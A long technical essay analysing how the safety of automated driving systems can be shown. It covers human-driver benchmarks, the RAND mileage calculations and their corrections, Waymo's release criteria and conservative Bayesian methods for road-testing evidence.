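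Finally, the comparison must count crashes the same way for human drivers and for the ADS fleet. When two cars collide, the police record one crash, but a fleet operator counts every crash that one of its own cars is in, so the human figure must count that collision once for each car. Otherwise, a fleet that drove exactly like people could appear to crash up to twice as often in two-car collisions. If the ADS figure includes low-speed scrapes, the human figure should include them too, or both should leave them out.

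The table shows how these choices affect the German benchmark. It starts from 690 million kilometres, roughly the midpoint of the range, and varies one choice at a time. The rows marked "assumed" are illustrations.

| Choice | Distance per fatal crash that the ADS must exceed |
|---|---|
| Midpoint, average driver, no margin | 690 million km |
| Worst year from 2015 to 2019 | 591 million km |
| Best year from 2015 to 2019 | 782 million km |
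| Every car counted (assumed: 1.5 cars per crash) | 460 million km |
| Drunk drivers excluded (assumed: shares as above) | 960 million km |
| Roads five times as dangerous (assumed) | 140 million km |
| ADS 10% safer | 770 million km |
| ADS four to five times as safe | 2.8 to 3.5 billion km |
| ADS 100 times as safe | 69 billion km |

The strictest figure is 500 times the most lenient. Most of that difference comes from the margin and the type of road, which are also the easiest choices for an outsider to check. Koopman and Widen suggest that a margin of ten or more would let analysts ignore the smaller corrections, though it would demand more safety than a positive balance requires.

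### When less harm overall is not enough

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition but argue that a vehicle must also meet several others. It should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or drive negligently. Its maker should follow the industry's safety standards, resolve regulators' concerns about each dangerous behaviour, and address ethical concerns such as blaming test drivers for a badly run programme.

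Koopman and Widen give more extreme examples of shifted risk than Burton's construction workers. They doubt that the public would accept automated vehicles that halved road deaths if everyone the vehicles hurt was a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall's less contrived example of a vehicle that saves 1,000 occupants and kills 100 additional pedestrians. According to Koopman and Widen, the European Commission's expert report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly recommends that no category of road user face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls.

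A rule that no group may be put at greater risk is very demanding if taken literally. With enough groups to compare, some group will look worse off by chance, and a vehicle that prevented hundreds of deaths could fail because of a small increase in harm to one group. Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding such shifts in risk may limit the benefits of the technology. Their position is easier to defend when the company could correct the shift at reasonable cost, since it can then protect the group without giving up the other gains.

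Negligence law raises a separate objection because courts judge conduct in the particular case. Someone who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian cannot avoid liability by pointing to 40 years of careful driving. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for a computer driver, with the manufacturer responsible. US regulators also already act on individual behaviours. They had Tesla recall cars that rolled through stop signs, regardless of the cars' overall crash rate.

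Avoiding legal fault is not enough either. Koopman and Widen describe a crash, based on a real one from 2022, in which a robotaxi turned left across the path of a speeding car because it predicted that the other car would also turn. The prediction was wrong, and the robotaxi stopped in the other car's lane. The speeding driver bore much of the blame, but a cautious human would have waited. They also imagine a fleet that is rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, always through the other driver's fault. Safety figures should therefore cover all crashes, with a separate comparison for those in which the ADS was at fault.

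Their third objection is that nobody can measure the net death rate at launch. When they wrote, robotaxi companies each claimed perhaps one to three million miles, while US drivers averaged one death per 74 million miles. Data on injuries and property damage accumulate sooner but may not predict deaths accurately. Every car in a fleet also runs the same driving software, so a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many serious crashes at once. A forecast that treats crashes as independent events would miss this risk.

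Junietz and colleagues agree that no company can prove an acceptable level of risk before launch, but draw a more permissive conclusion. They point to Airbus data showing that each new generation of airliner at first had a higher fatal accident rate than existing aircraft, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. They think automated vehicles may follow the same path and recommend close monitoring and rapid correction. Koopman and Widen regard this as another shift of risk, from future road users to present ones. Their argument is more convincing for pedestrians, who, unlike airline passengers, did not choose to take part, and who cannot benefit from later improvements if they are killed in the first year.

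### Waymo's reply

Waymo agrees with much of this. Favarò and colleagues cite Koopman and Widen's paper when they call it a "false choice" to set total crash outcomes against conduct in single events. They argue that a company needs both kinds of evidence. Several of Waymo's twelve release criteria directly address the objections.

One criterion covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Reviewers examine how the ADS behaves close to them and compare results such as collision rates with targets. This should reveal a vehicle that protects its passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk. It may not reveal a shift in risk within the group, such as a greater risk to children or roadworkers, unless the reviewers look for one. The criterion also does not require risk to fall for each type of road user.

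Waymo addresses negligence by converting traffic rules into testable requirements and setting targets for violations per mile or success per encounter. It also tests how well the ADS avoids collisions that other people initiate, which answers much of the objection about the left turn. But a target rate still allows some violations. If one of them kills somebody, a low rate is no defence, and no release criterion can settle who is liable.

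Waymo predicts the death rate at launch. It combines real collisions with simulated ones, compares the expected rates at each level of severity with an adjusted human benchmark, and checks the prediction after release. It also caps the miles a new release may drive, to limit the harm if the prediction is wrong. These precautions are sensible, but they do not measure the death rate. Waymo's growth has weakened the objection for its own fleet, which drives 74 million miles in less than five months at its February 2026 pace. The objection still applies to a new company and, to some extent, to each major change in Waymo's software or operating area.

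The remaining disagreement is about how to combine the results. Koopman and Widen want a vehicle to pass every test. Waymo's senior staff weigh twelve criteria together, none of which has formal priority. Favarò and colleagues write that a single event can block a release and has done so, but also that one failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable. Waymo's process could therefore let a good overall crash rate compensate for a weak result on pedestrians. Waymo could prevent this by publishing a minimum result for each group of road users that no other result can offset.

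## What crash-free miles can show

A vehicle can be checked against a criterion, such as no more deaths per mile than with human drivers, by driving it and counting the deaths. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one every 92 million miles, a test fleet will usually have none to count. A count of zero is stronger evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion the farther the fleet has driven.

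### The failure-free bound

Let *F* be the probability of a death in any one mile, and suppose that what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of driving a mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and the chance of driving *n* such miles in a row is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence *C* that the true rate is no higher than *F* is

*C* = 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ

Solving for the distance gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*). When *F* is very small, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*. For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln 0.05, or about −3, so *n* is about 3/*F*. Conversely, after *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

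Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

To show with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion, a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths that the criterion allows, without causing a death. Driving just the average distance without a death is weak evidence, because a fleet that exactly matches the criterion has a 37% chance of doing so.

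"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures over that distance would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). People often misread it as a 95% probability that the vehicle is safe enough, but that probability also depends on how likely the vehicle was to be safe before the test.

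### The three questions in the RAND study

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 vehicles and about 1.3 million miles of autonomous driving, with 11 crashes and no deaths. That was far too few miles to compare its injuries or deaths with those of human drivers, so Kalra and Paddock calculated how many would be enough.

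"Driving to Safety" first calculates how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that its death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. At 99% confidence, the distance rises to about 420 million miles. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, it falls to 64 million, but then a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass half the time.

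They also asked how far the fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, a count of *x* deaths has a standard deviation of about √*x*. The 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is then 1.96/√*x*. Setting this to 0.2 gives *x* = (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars. No regulator would allow a test that needs 96 deaths to finish, so an estimate this precise can only come from vehicles already in general use.

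The third question was how far the fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers when it really is 20% safer. Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a vehicle that is no safer than a human, which Kalra and Paddock limit to a 5% chance, or it can fail one that is safer. The chance of passing a vehicle that deserves to pass is the test's power, which they set at 80%. If *H* is the human rate and *A* the true improvement, their formula simplifies to

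*n* = (1 − *A*)/*A*² × (1.645 + 0.842)²/*H*

The two numbers in the bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. For *A* = 0.2, the required distance is about 11 billion miles. A test of 5 billion miles would have only 50% power, so it would miss a real improvement of that size half the time. The required distance grows quickly as the improvement shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for a vehicle that is 5% safer.

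Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same calculations give much shorter distances:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
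| A true 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, alongside road testing. They also mention a more lenient test, which a vehicle may pass if it is at most slightly worse than a human. If a regulator tolerated a rate up to 20% worse and the vehicle was actually 20% better, the company would need about 3.6 billion miles, still far beyond any test programme.

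### Where the normal approximation breaks

The formulas for the second and third questions replace the Poisson distribution with a normal one. Kalra and Paddock say this works when the expected number of failures is above 30 and suggest an exact calculation otherwise. But their chart for the third question uses the approximation for improvements of up to 90%, where it fails badly. At 80% power, the expected number of deaths falls below 30 once the vehicle is more than about 31% safer than a human.

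For a vehicle 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles. This cannot be right, since even a fleet without a single death needs 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. The vehicle would be expected to have only 0.4 deaths over 177 million miles, and a normal curve poorly describes a count that is usually zero. When the count is zero, the approximate confidence interval also has zero width, so one mile without a death would wrongly count as proof that the car never kills anyone.

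An exact test starts with the number of deaths the fleet may have and still pass. The distance must then be long enough that a fleet with the human death rate would pass at most 5% of the time. With no deaths allowed, the distance is 275 million miles, and a fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers would pass only 55% of the time. Allowing one death raises the distance to 435 million miles and the safer fleet's chance of passing to 75%. Allowing two raises them to 578 million miles and 87%. The shortest test with at least 80% power is therefore about 580 million miles, more than three times what the approximation gives.

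| True improvement over human drivers | Normal approximation | Exact Poisson test | Deaths allowed in the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 billion miles | 13 billion miles | about 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

Correcting the error does not make road testing more practical, because the exact distances are all longer. But the often-quoted 11 billion miles applies to a vehicle only slightly safer than a human driver. If a vehicle is five times as safe, its maker can show that it is safer than human drivers in about a twentieth of that distance. Showing that it is five times as safe is much harder. It would take about 1.4 billion miles without any deaths, because the death rate must be shown to be below a fifth of the human rate.

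### Driving on until the test passes

Suppose a fleet has one death in its first 275 million miles and so fails the test that allows none. The company might continue to 435 million miles, where one death is still a pass, and if a second person dies, to 578 million. Each of these tests, taken alone, would pass a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver 5% of the time. But each extension gives the vehicle another chance to pass, so the probability rises to 7.6% with one extension, 9.4% with two and 10.8% with three. If the company kept extending the test indefinitely, such a vehicle would eventually pass.

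Restarting the count after each death is worse, because each new attempt at 275 million miles without a death gives the same vehicle another 5% chance of passing. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 40%. A company will usually say that it has fixed the cause of the death and is now testing a better vehicle. That may be true, but the new count alone cannot show whether the fix worked or the vehicle was lucky.

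The remedy is to set the rules before the test begins. A company that wants the option to extend the test once can require 97.5% confidence at each stage, which keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 5%. The first stage then needs 338 million clean miles instead of 275 million. Anyone assessing a company's claim therefore needs to know when the company chose its stopping point and whether it has left out any earlier counts.

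### The assumptions behind the distances

The worked example of road testing in ISO 21448, for automatic emergency braking, uses the same Poisson model. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) list the model's assumptions: two events practically never happen at once, the expected number of events is proportional to distance, and events are independent of one another. They also reviewed proposals for reducing road testing and found that all had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could replace road testing entirely.

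A constant rate is plausible only for a finished vehicle in stable conditions. Zhao and colleagues partly defend assuming one for vehicles that are still changing. They argue that if a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, prevents most serious failures, the overall rate may stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. They mention an earlier study in which the accident rates of automated vehicles appeared constant over time, but they do not think this is enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

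The assumption that deaths are independent is the one most likely to make a dangerous fleet look safe. Imagine a fleet that drives four million miles a week. Its software normally never kills anyone, but it handles citywide power cuts so badly that five people die in each one. If such power cuts happen once every two years on average, the fleet's long-run rate is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly worse than the rate for human drivers. If the deaths were independent, the fleet would have less than a 4% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. But the deaths happen only in power cuts, and the fleet drives those miles in only 16 months, so its chance of finishing without a death is about 52%. Driving more miles in the same months would not help much. To reveal the problem, the fleet would have to drive through more power cuts, or engineers would have to test directly how the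 software handles them.

*Certified Control* (2021) states that a good record over many miles loses its validity as soon as the code changes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of a company that completes a 30-billion-mile test and must start again after an update, because nobody can know whether the update introduced a new failure. On this strict view, a fleet driving four million miles a week with monthly updates would have only about 17 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the death rate is below about 17 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

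Discarding all the miles driven before an update is too strict if the company has changed only a small part of the software and can show that the rest behaves as before. But an update meant to fix one fault can add a worse one, so counting those miles in full is too generous, and the formula has no way to count them in part.

The miles must also represent the roads and conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only a tenth of them at night. The result supports a claim about that mixture of day and night. The 27.5 million night miles alone put an upper limit of only about 11 deaths per 100 million miles on the night-time rate. If the driverless service runs mainly at night, the 275 million total is misleading.

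Finally, the formulas treat the human death rate as known. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that it isn't, partly because it changes, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it then rose from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic, as some people drove faster, drunk or without seat belts. A fleet needs 270 million miles without a death when the human rate is 1.11 but only 219 million when it is 1.37, so worse human driving makes the test easier to pass.

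Deaths are not quite independent even when crashes are, because one crash can kill several people. In 2015, 32,166 fatal crashes in the United States killed 35,091 people. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths would lower the benchmark by about 8% and raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

Counting vehicles in fatal crashes instead of deaths lowers the required mileage. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites an estimate by Smith that an automated vehicle would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash for 99% confidence, compared with about 420 million by the RAND method. Smith's figure is lower mainly because more vehicles are involved in fatal crashes than people are killed. At 95% confidence, counting vehicles, which is how fleet operators record crashes, requires about 200 million miles.

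### The same problem in aircraft software

Computer scientists had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft two decades earlier. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing. For this observer, the program has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds to a billion more.

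In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much it would help to run many copies of a program in parallel. If the program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Their appendix also sets out an exact test that limits both kinds of error, so an alternative to the normal approximation was available long before the RAND study.

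Engineers fix faults as testing reveals them, which improves reliability, but both papers find that progress slows down too quickly to solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

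Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for a program in a NASA experiment and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before its predicted failure rate was low enough for an aircraft. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

These results are about testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini accept that years of use by many customers eventually show some complex systems to be extremely reliable, but they argue that nobody can establish this from test results before the system enters service. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recognises the difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, although it also highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software.

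Death rates are easier to check for road vehicles than for airliners. At 25 mph, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure per 10 million hours, so matching human drivers does not quite require it. The human rate is also about 270 times the airliner limit. A large fleet can therefore collect enough hours within a few years to check a claim about driving deaths, which no fleet could do for the aircraft requirement.

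### What larger fleets have changed

Much of the criticism of the RAND study concerns its hypothetical fleet of 100 cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 vehicles driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He also doubts that Poisson models suit software failures.

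His arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND study was about whether a vehicle is safe enough to be allowed into mass operation, not whether one already in mass operation has proved safe. He compared this with certifying an airliner. Regulators can see afterwards that most types had few accidents, but at certification they must judge whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions. Similarly, a company cannot justify putting its first driverless car on the road with miles that 100,000 such cars would only drive later.

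Strigini also accepts that the assumption of an unchanging vehicle and environment is usually false. He still finds the calculation useful, because if a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even under ideal conditions, it has certainly claimed too much.

A few million miles can reveal a lot about crashes, and it is reasonable to expect a car that rarely crashes to kill few people. This is another objection to focusing on deaths, but the ratio of injuries to deaths may not be the same for an ADS as for human drivers, who have about 71 reported injuries for every death. If an ADS halved the number of injuries but each was three times as likely to be fatal, deaths would rise by 50%.

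Several of the study's practical claims are now out of date. Kalra and Paddock thought comparing injuries would take an impractical number of miles unless the vehicle was at least 25% better than a human. They estimated that detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless total reached 200 million miles in February 2026. Useful comparisons of injuries came much earlier because the differences were larger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark over 7.1 million driverless miles. By the exact method, an improvement of that size takes about 8 million miles to detect with 80% power.

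Fleets will also soon be able to drive enough miles to test some claims about death rates. At four million miles a week, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months and 578 million in less than three years. The longest distances remain impractical, because at that pace estimating a human-like death rate to within 20% would take 42 years, and showing a 20% improvement would take about 60.

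The study's main conclusion still holds for a company that has not yet removed the safety driver. Driving 275 million miles with 100 test cars would take 12.5 years, and the results would partly reflect the safety driver's performance. If a company drove only the 50,000 miles California requires in each testing phase and had no deaths, it could be 95% confident only that its rate was below about 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 5,500 times the human rate. Having no crashes at all over that distance would also be weak evidence of safety, since at the rate of reported crashes for human drivers, there is a 91% chance of driving that far without one.

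## Adding what was known before road testing

The RAND calculation uses only how far a vehicle has driven and how many people it has killed. A company considering removing the safety driver knows much more. Its engineers have run simulations, reviewed the design and tested the parts, and they would not have put the car on a public road if they expected it to kill someone.

Bayesian statistics can combine what was known before road testing with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible death rates before road testing. Bayes' theorem then shifts probability towards the rates that best explain the test results. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability that the vehicle is safe enough, which a classical confidence level does not.

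If a test produces hundreds of deaths, the data outweigh most priors, and assessors who began with very different views reach similar answers. If it produces none, the prior can determine the result. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from zero to one death per mile as equally likely, leads to almost exactly RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that the vehicle is no worse than human drivers. The Jeffreys prior, which guidance on nuclear risk suggests, gives more weight to very low rates and reduces the requirement to about 176 million miles. The difference of about 100 million miles comes entirely from the choice of prior. Neither prior describes what anyone believes. The uniform prior, for example, implies an even chance that the car kills more than one person every two miles.

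### The worst prior that fits

Zhao and colleagues avoid choosing a full prior distribution. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a prior confidence *θ* that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and a lower bound on the rate. The bound is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim. Anyone who accepts the statements and the model should therefore be at least that confident.

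If nobody has died, this worst prior has only two points. It puts probability *θ* exactly at the goal, the highest rate the assessor's statement allows. It puts the rest just above the claimed limit *p*, where the vehicle only just fails to meet the claim and is hardest to expose. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − *p*)ⁿ in the second, so the posterior confidence is at least

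*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence *c* and solving for the distance gives

*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / (*θ*(1 − *c*))] / (*p* − *ε*)

In the paper's main example, the claim is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal is a hundred times lower, about 0.01. With 90% prior confidence and 95% required, the expression in square brackets is 0.95 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.05) = 2.11, and its logarithm is 0.747. Dividing by the difference between the two rates, 1.079 per 100 million miles, gives 69 million miles. The same formula gives the other distances:

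| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death for 95% posterior confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Starting from 10% prior confidence requires more miles than starting from the uniform prior, even though the uniform prior gives the car only about a one in 92 million chance of being as safe as a human driver. This is because the uniform prior places nearly all the doubt on cars so dangerous that they would kill someone almost at once, so a short drive without a death removes most of it. The worst prior places the doubt on cars that are only just too dangerous, and those take hundreds of millions of miles to rule out.

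The assessor's statement reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the road test alone is weak evidence. The test raises confidence from 90% to 95%, and the engineers had to supply the initial 90%. The 50,000 miles that California requires in each testing phase would raise confidence from 90% to 90.005%. Strigini notes that flights before certification add similarly little confidence in an airliner.

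The exact goal matters less than the assessor's confidence in it. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times as safe as a human driver needs 69 million miles of road testing. With the same confidence that the car is ten times as safe, the distance is 76 million miles, and for twice as safe it is 137 million. A company therefore gains little by arguing that its car is a hundred times as safe rather than ten.

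The goal has to be stricter than the claim. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the car matches human drivers, no amount of driving will raise the guaranteed confidence in that claim above 90%. This is because the worst prior puts its two points at almost the same rate, and no road test can distinguish them. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, and it needs more miles than RAND's method if the claim is very close to the goal.

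### What one death does

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company whose vehicle has killed someone. The company finds no design fault, blames bad luck and asks to continue testing. With 90% prior confidence, one death raises the distance needed for the same claim from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The classical test that allows one death requires 435 million miles.

The increase is so large because the worst prior changes once there is a death. The point that represents a safe car moves from the goal down to the lower bound, which the paper sets at one death per quadrillion miles, roughly the distance driven in the United States in 300 years. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. If the death came just after the car had completed 69 million miles, the guaranteed confidence would fall from 95% to about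 two in a million.

No sensible assessor would lose that much confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, acknowledge that nobody could choose this prior in advance, because which prior is worst depends on the test results. They defend it as a belief consistent with what the assessor was willing to state, and so one the assessor could have held. The figure is therefore a lower bound on the assessor's confidence, but a poor estimate of it.

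The lower bound also makes the result after a death hard to use. It has no effect on the distance while nobody has died, so an assessor might choose it casually. But setting it at one death per trillion miles would reduce the distance after one death from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from past accidents caused by catastrophic hardware failures, but such records are unlikely to distinguish a rate of one death per trillion miles from one per quadrillion.

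The methods still differ widely when there are many deaths. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the vehicle's rate is 20% better than the human rate requires 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior and 79 billion with the conservative method at 90% prior confidence. The paper also lists RAND's figure of about 5 billion miles, but that is for an easier test, which only has to show that the vehicle is safer than a human driver.

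### Moving to a new city or updating the software

When the software or the city changes, the classical formula cannot give partial weight to earlier miles. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to do this by having the assessor add a second number, the confidence that the death rate in the new city, or with the new version, is no higher than before. They describe this as a formal version of arguments such as the railway principle GAMAB.

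The table applies their formula to the same claim and goal. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal in the first city, and nobody has died in either city.

| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Miles needed there, with none driven in the first | Miles needed there, after 69 million in the first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | none |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
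| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

(Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as around 170 million.) With 99% confidence, the miles already driven in the first city reduce the number needed in the second by 60 million. With 80%, the reduction is only 17 million, because the worst prior puts the other 20% on a car that is almost perfect in the first city and just too dangerous in the second. Miles without a death in the first city make such a car look more likely. Beyond about 360 million miles in the first city, a stage the paper calls "too good to be true", each further mile there increases the distance needed in the second.

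A company that could directly justify 90% confidence in the goal for the second city would need only 69 million miles there, so it would do better to ignore the first city. Zhao and colleagues recognise this apparent paradox, but reply that in their model the assessor has such confidence only for the first city, and that discarding knowledge may be unwise.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, let the assessor state confidence in the goal for both environments. Their example is a car that has driven in a city in winter and will drive there in summer. They count traffic scenarios instead of miles. The goal is one failure in 10,000 scenarios, and the claim is one in 1,000. The assessor is 80% confident of the goal in each season and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure,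 adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios helps less and less.

They base the 90% on adverse scenarios falling from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer. This comparison depends on which scenarios are listed as adverse. If the list covers rain and darkness but omits children playing in the street, it will make summer look safer than it is. The fall from 14% to 9% also doesn't show why confidence should be 90% rather than 80%, a difference that would matter a great deal in the example with two cities.

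The 2026 framework assumes that the vehicle itself stays the same and leaves software updates to future work. The earlier formula allows for an update, but the company has to justify its confidence that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing each version in simulators before release and building libraries of regression tests, which check that the software still handles situations it handled before. These tests may justify 99% confidence after a small change to conventional code. They are less convincing after engineers retrain a neural network, because its behaviour may change in situations that nobody thought to test.

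### When cautious assumptions produce optimism

Zhao and colleagues show that trying to be conservative by using a known worst-case prior can backfire, because which prior is worst depends on what the assessor wants to know.

Suppose an assessor uses the prior that gives the highest expected death rate. With 90% confidence in the goal and a million miles without a death, this prior puts the remaining 10% on a car that kills about one person per million miles, because that rate raises the expected death rate most. But such a car would probably have killed someone already, so the clean record removes much of the doubt. Using this prior, the assessor would calculate about 96% confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers, whereas the true worst case is 90.1%. The assessor would accept the car after a million miles instead of 69 million, while believing that the calculation was cautious.

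Incomplete records can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor, software that checks the main system's plans and intervenes if one looks dangerous. The monitor can make two types of error: intervening unnecessarily and failing to intervene when it should. If it has made no errors, it doesn't matter whether the records distinguish the two types. After one error, an assessor who knows only that the monitor made an error can regain 95% confidence after enough correct decisions, but an assessor who knows the type may never regain it. This can happen if the assessor's prior allows for a good monitor that makes only one type of error, because an error of the other type rules that monitor out.

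The second assessor can recover if earlier evidence shows that even good monitors sometimes make both kinds of error, but may need about a thousand times as many correct decisions as the first assessor does. The example's reliability targets are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them into deaths per mile. When records are missing, they calculate the result for every possible mix of errors and use the lowest.

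Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, argues that a single overall rate is not enough because the probability of a catastrophic failure per mile varies with driving conditions. According to Salako and Muhammad, Popov also found that conservative inference with one overall rate can be more optimistic than a model that separates the operating modes. Salako and Muhammad accept this finding but reply that the method guarantees the worst case only for the evidence and model the assessor gives it. The guarantee is therefore weaker than "conservative" suggests, since a company may not know which conditions it should have separated.

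The assumption that failures are independent causes a similar problem. When Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about it, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as the monitor makes more decisions without an error, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long error-free record could mean that the monitor is reliable, or that its conditions have been easy so far, as with a fleet that has not yet experienced a citywide power cut.

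### Where 90% confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. Driverless cars have no such record. Showing with 95% confidence that one system is a hundred times as safe as human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death, or more than 130 years at the pace Waymo reported in February 2026. Showing that it is ten times as safe would still take 2.7 billion miles.

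The assessor therefore has to rely on engineering evidence. The core software is the hardest part to assess because it learns its behaviour from data, and engineers have no established way to prove that a large learned system is correct. Zhao and colleagues propose pairing the learned software with a simple safety monitor that does not use machine learning and can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify the monitor by conventional methods, and confidence in it could then support confidence in the whole vehicle.

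This could work for some hazards. A monitor that brakes for any solid object in the car's path does not have to identify the object. But the monitor that Salako and Muhammad describe receives the main system's planned path and its tracks of nearby objects. If the main system has missed a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on those tracks will miss the pedestrian too. A monitor with its own pedestrian detector would avoid this, but it would probably need machine learning and so lose the simplicity that made it easy to verify. Stopping doesn't always help, either. In the left-turn crash that Koopman and Widen describe, the robotaxi had stopped in the other car's lane.

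The monitor must also be very reliable. Suppose the learned software makes one potentially fatal mistake per million miles. To make the car a hundred times as safe as a human driver, the monitor must miss no more than about one mistake in 9,200. If 1% of the mistakes are of a kind it cannot detect, the car will cause about one death per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. To show by testing that the monitor is reliable enough, engineers would need to see it catch about 27,500 mistakes in a row. They would have to create most of these in simulation, and the simulated mistakes would have to resemble those the software makes on the road.

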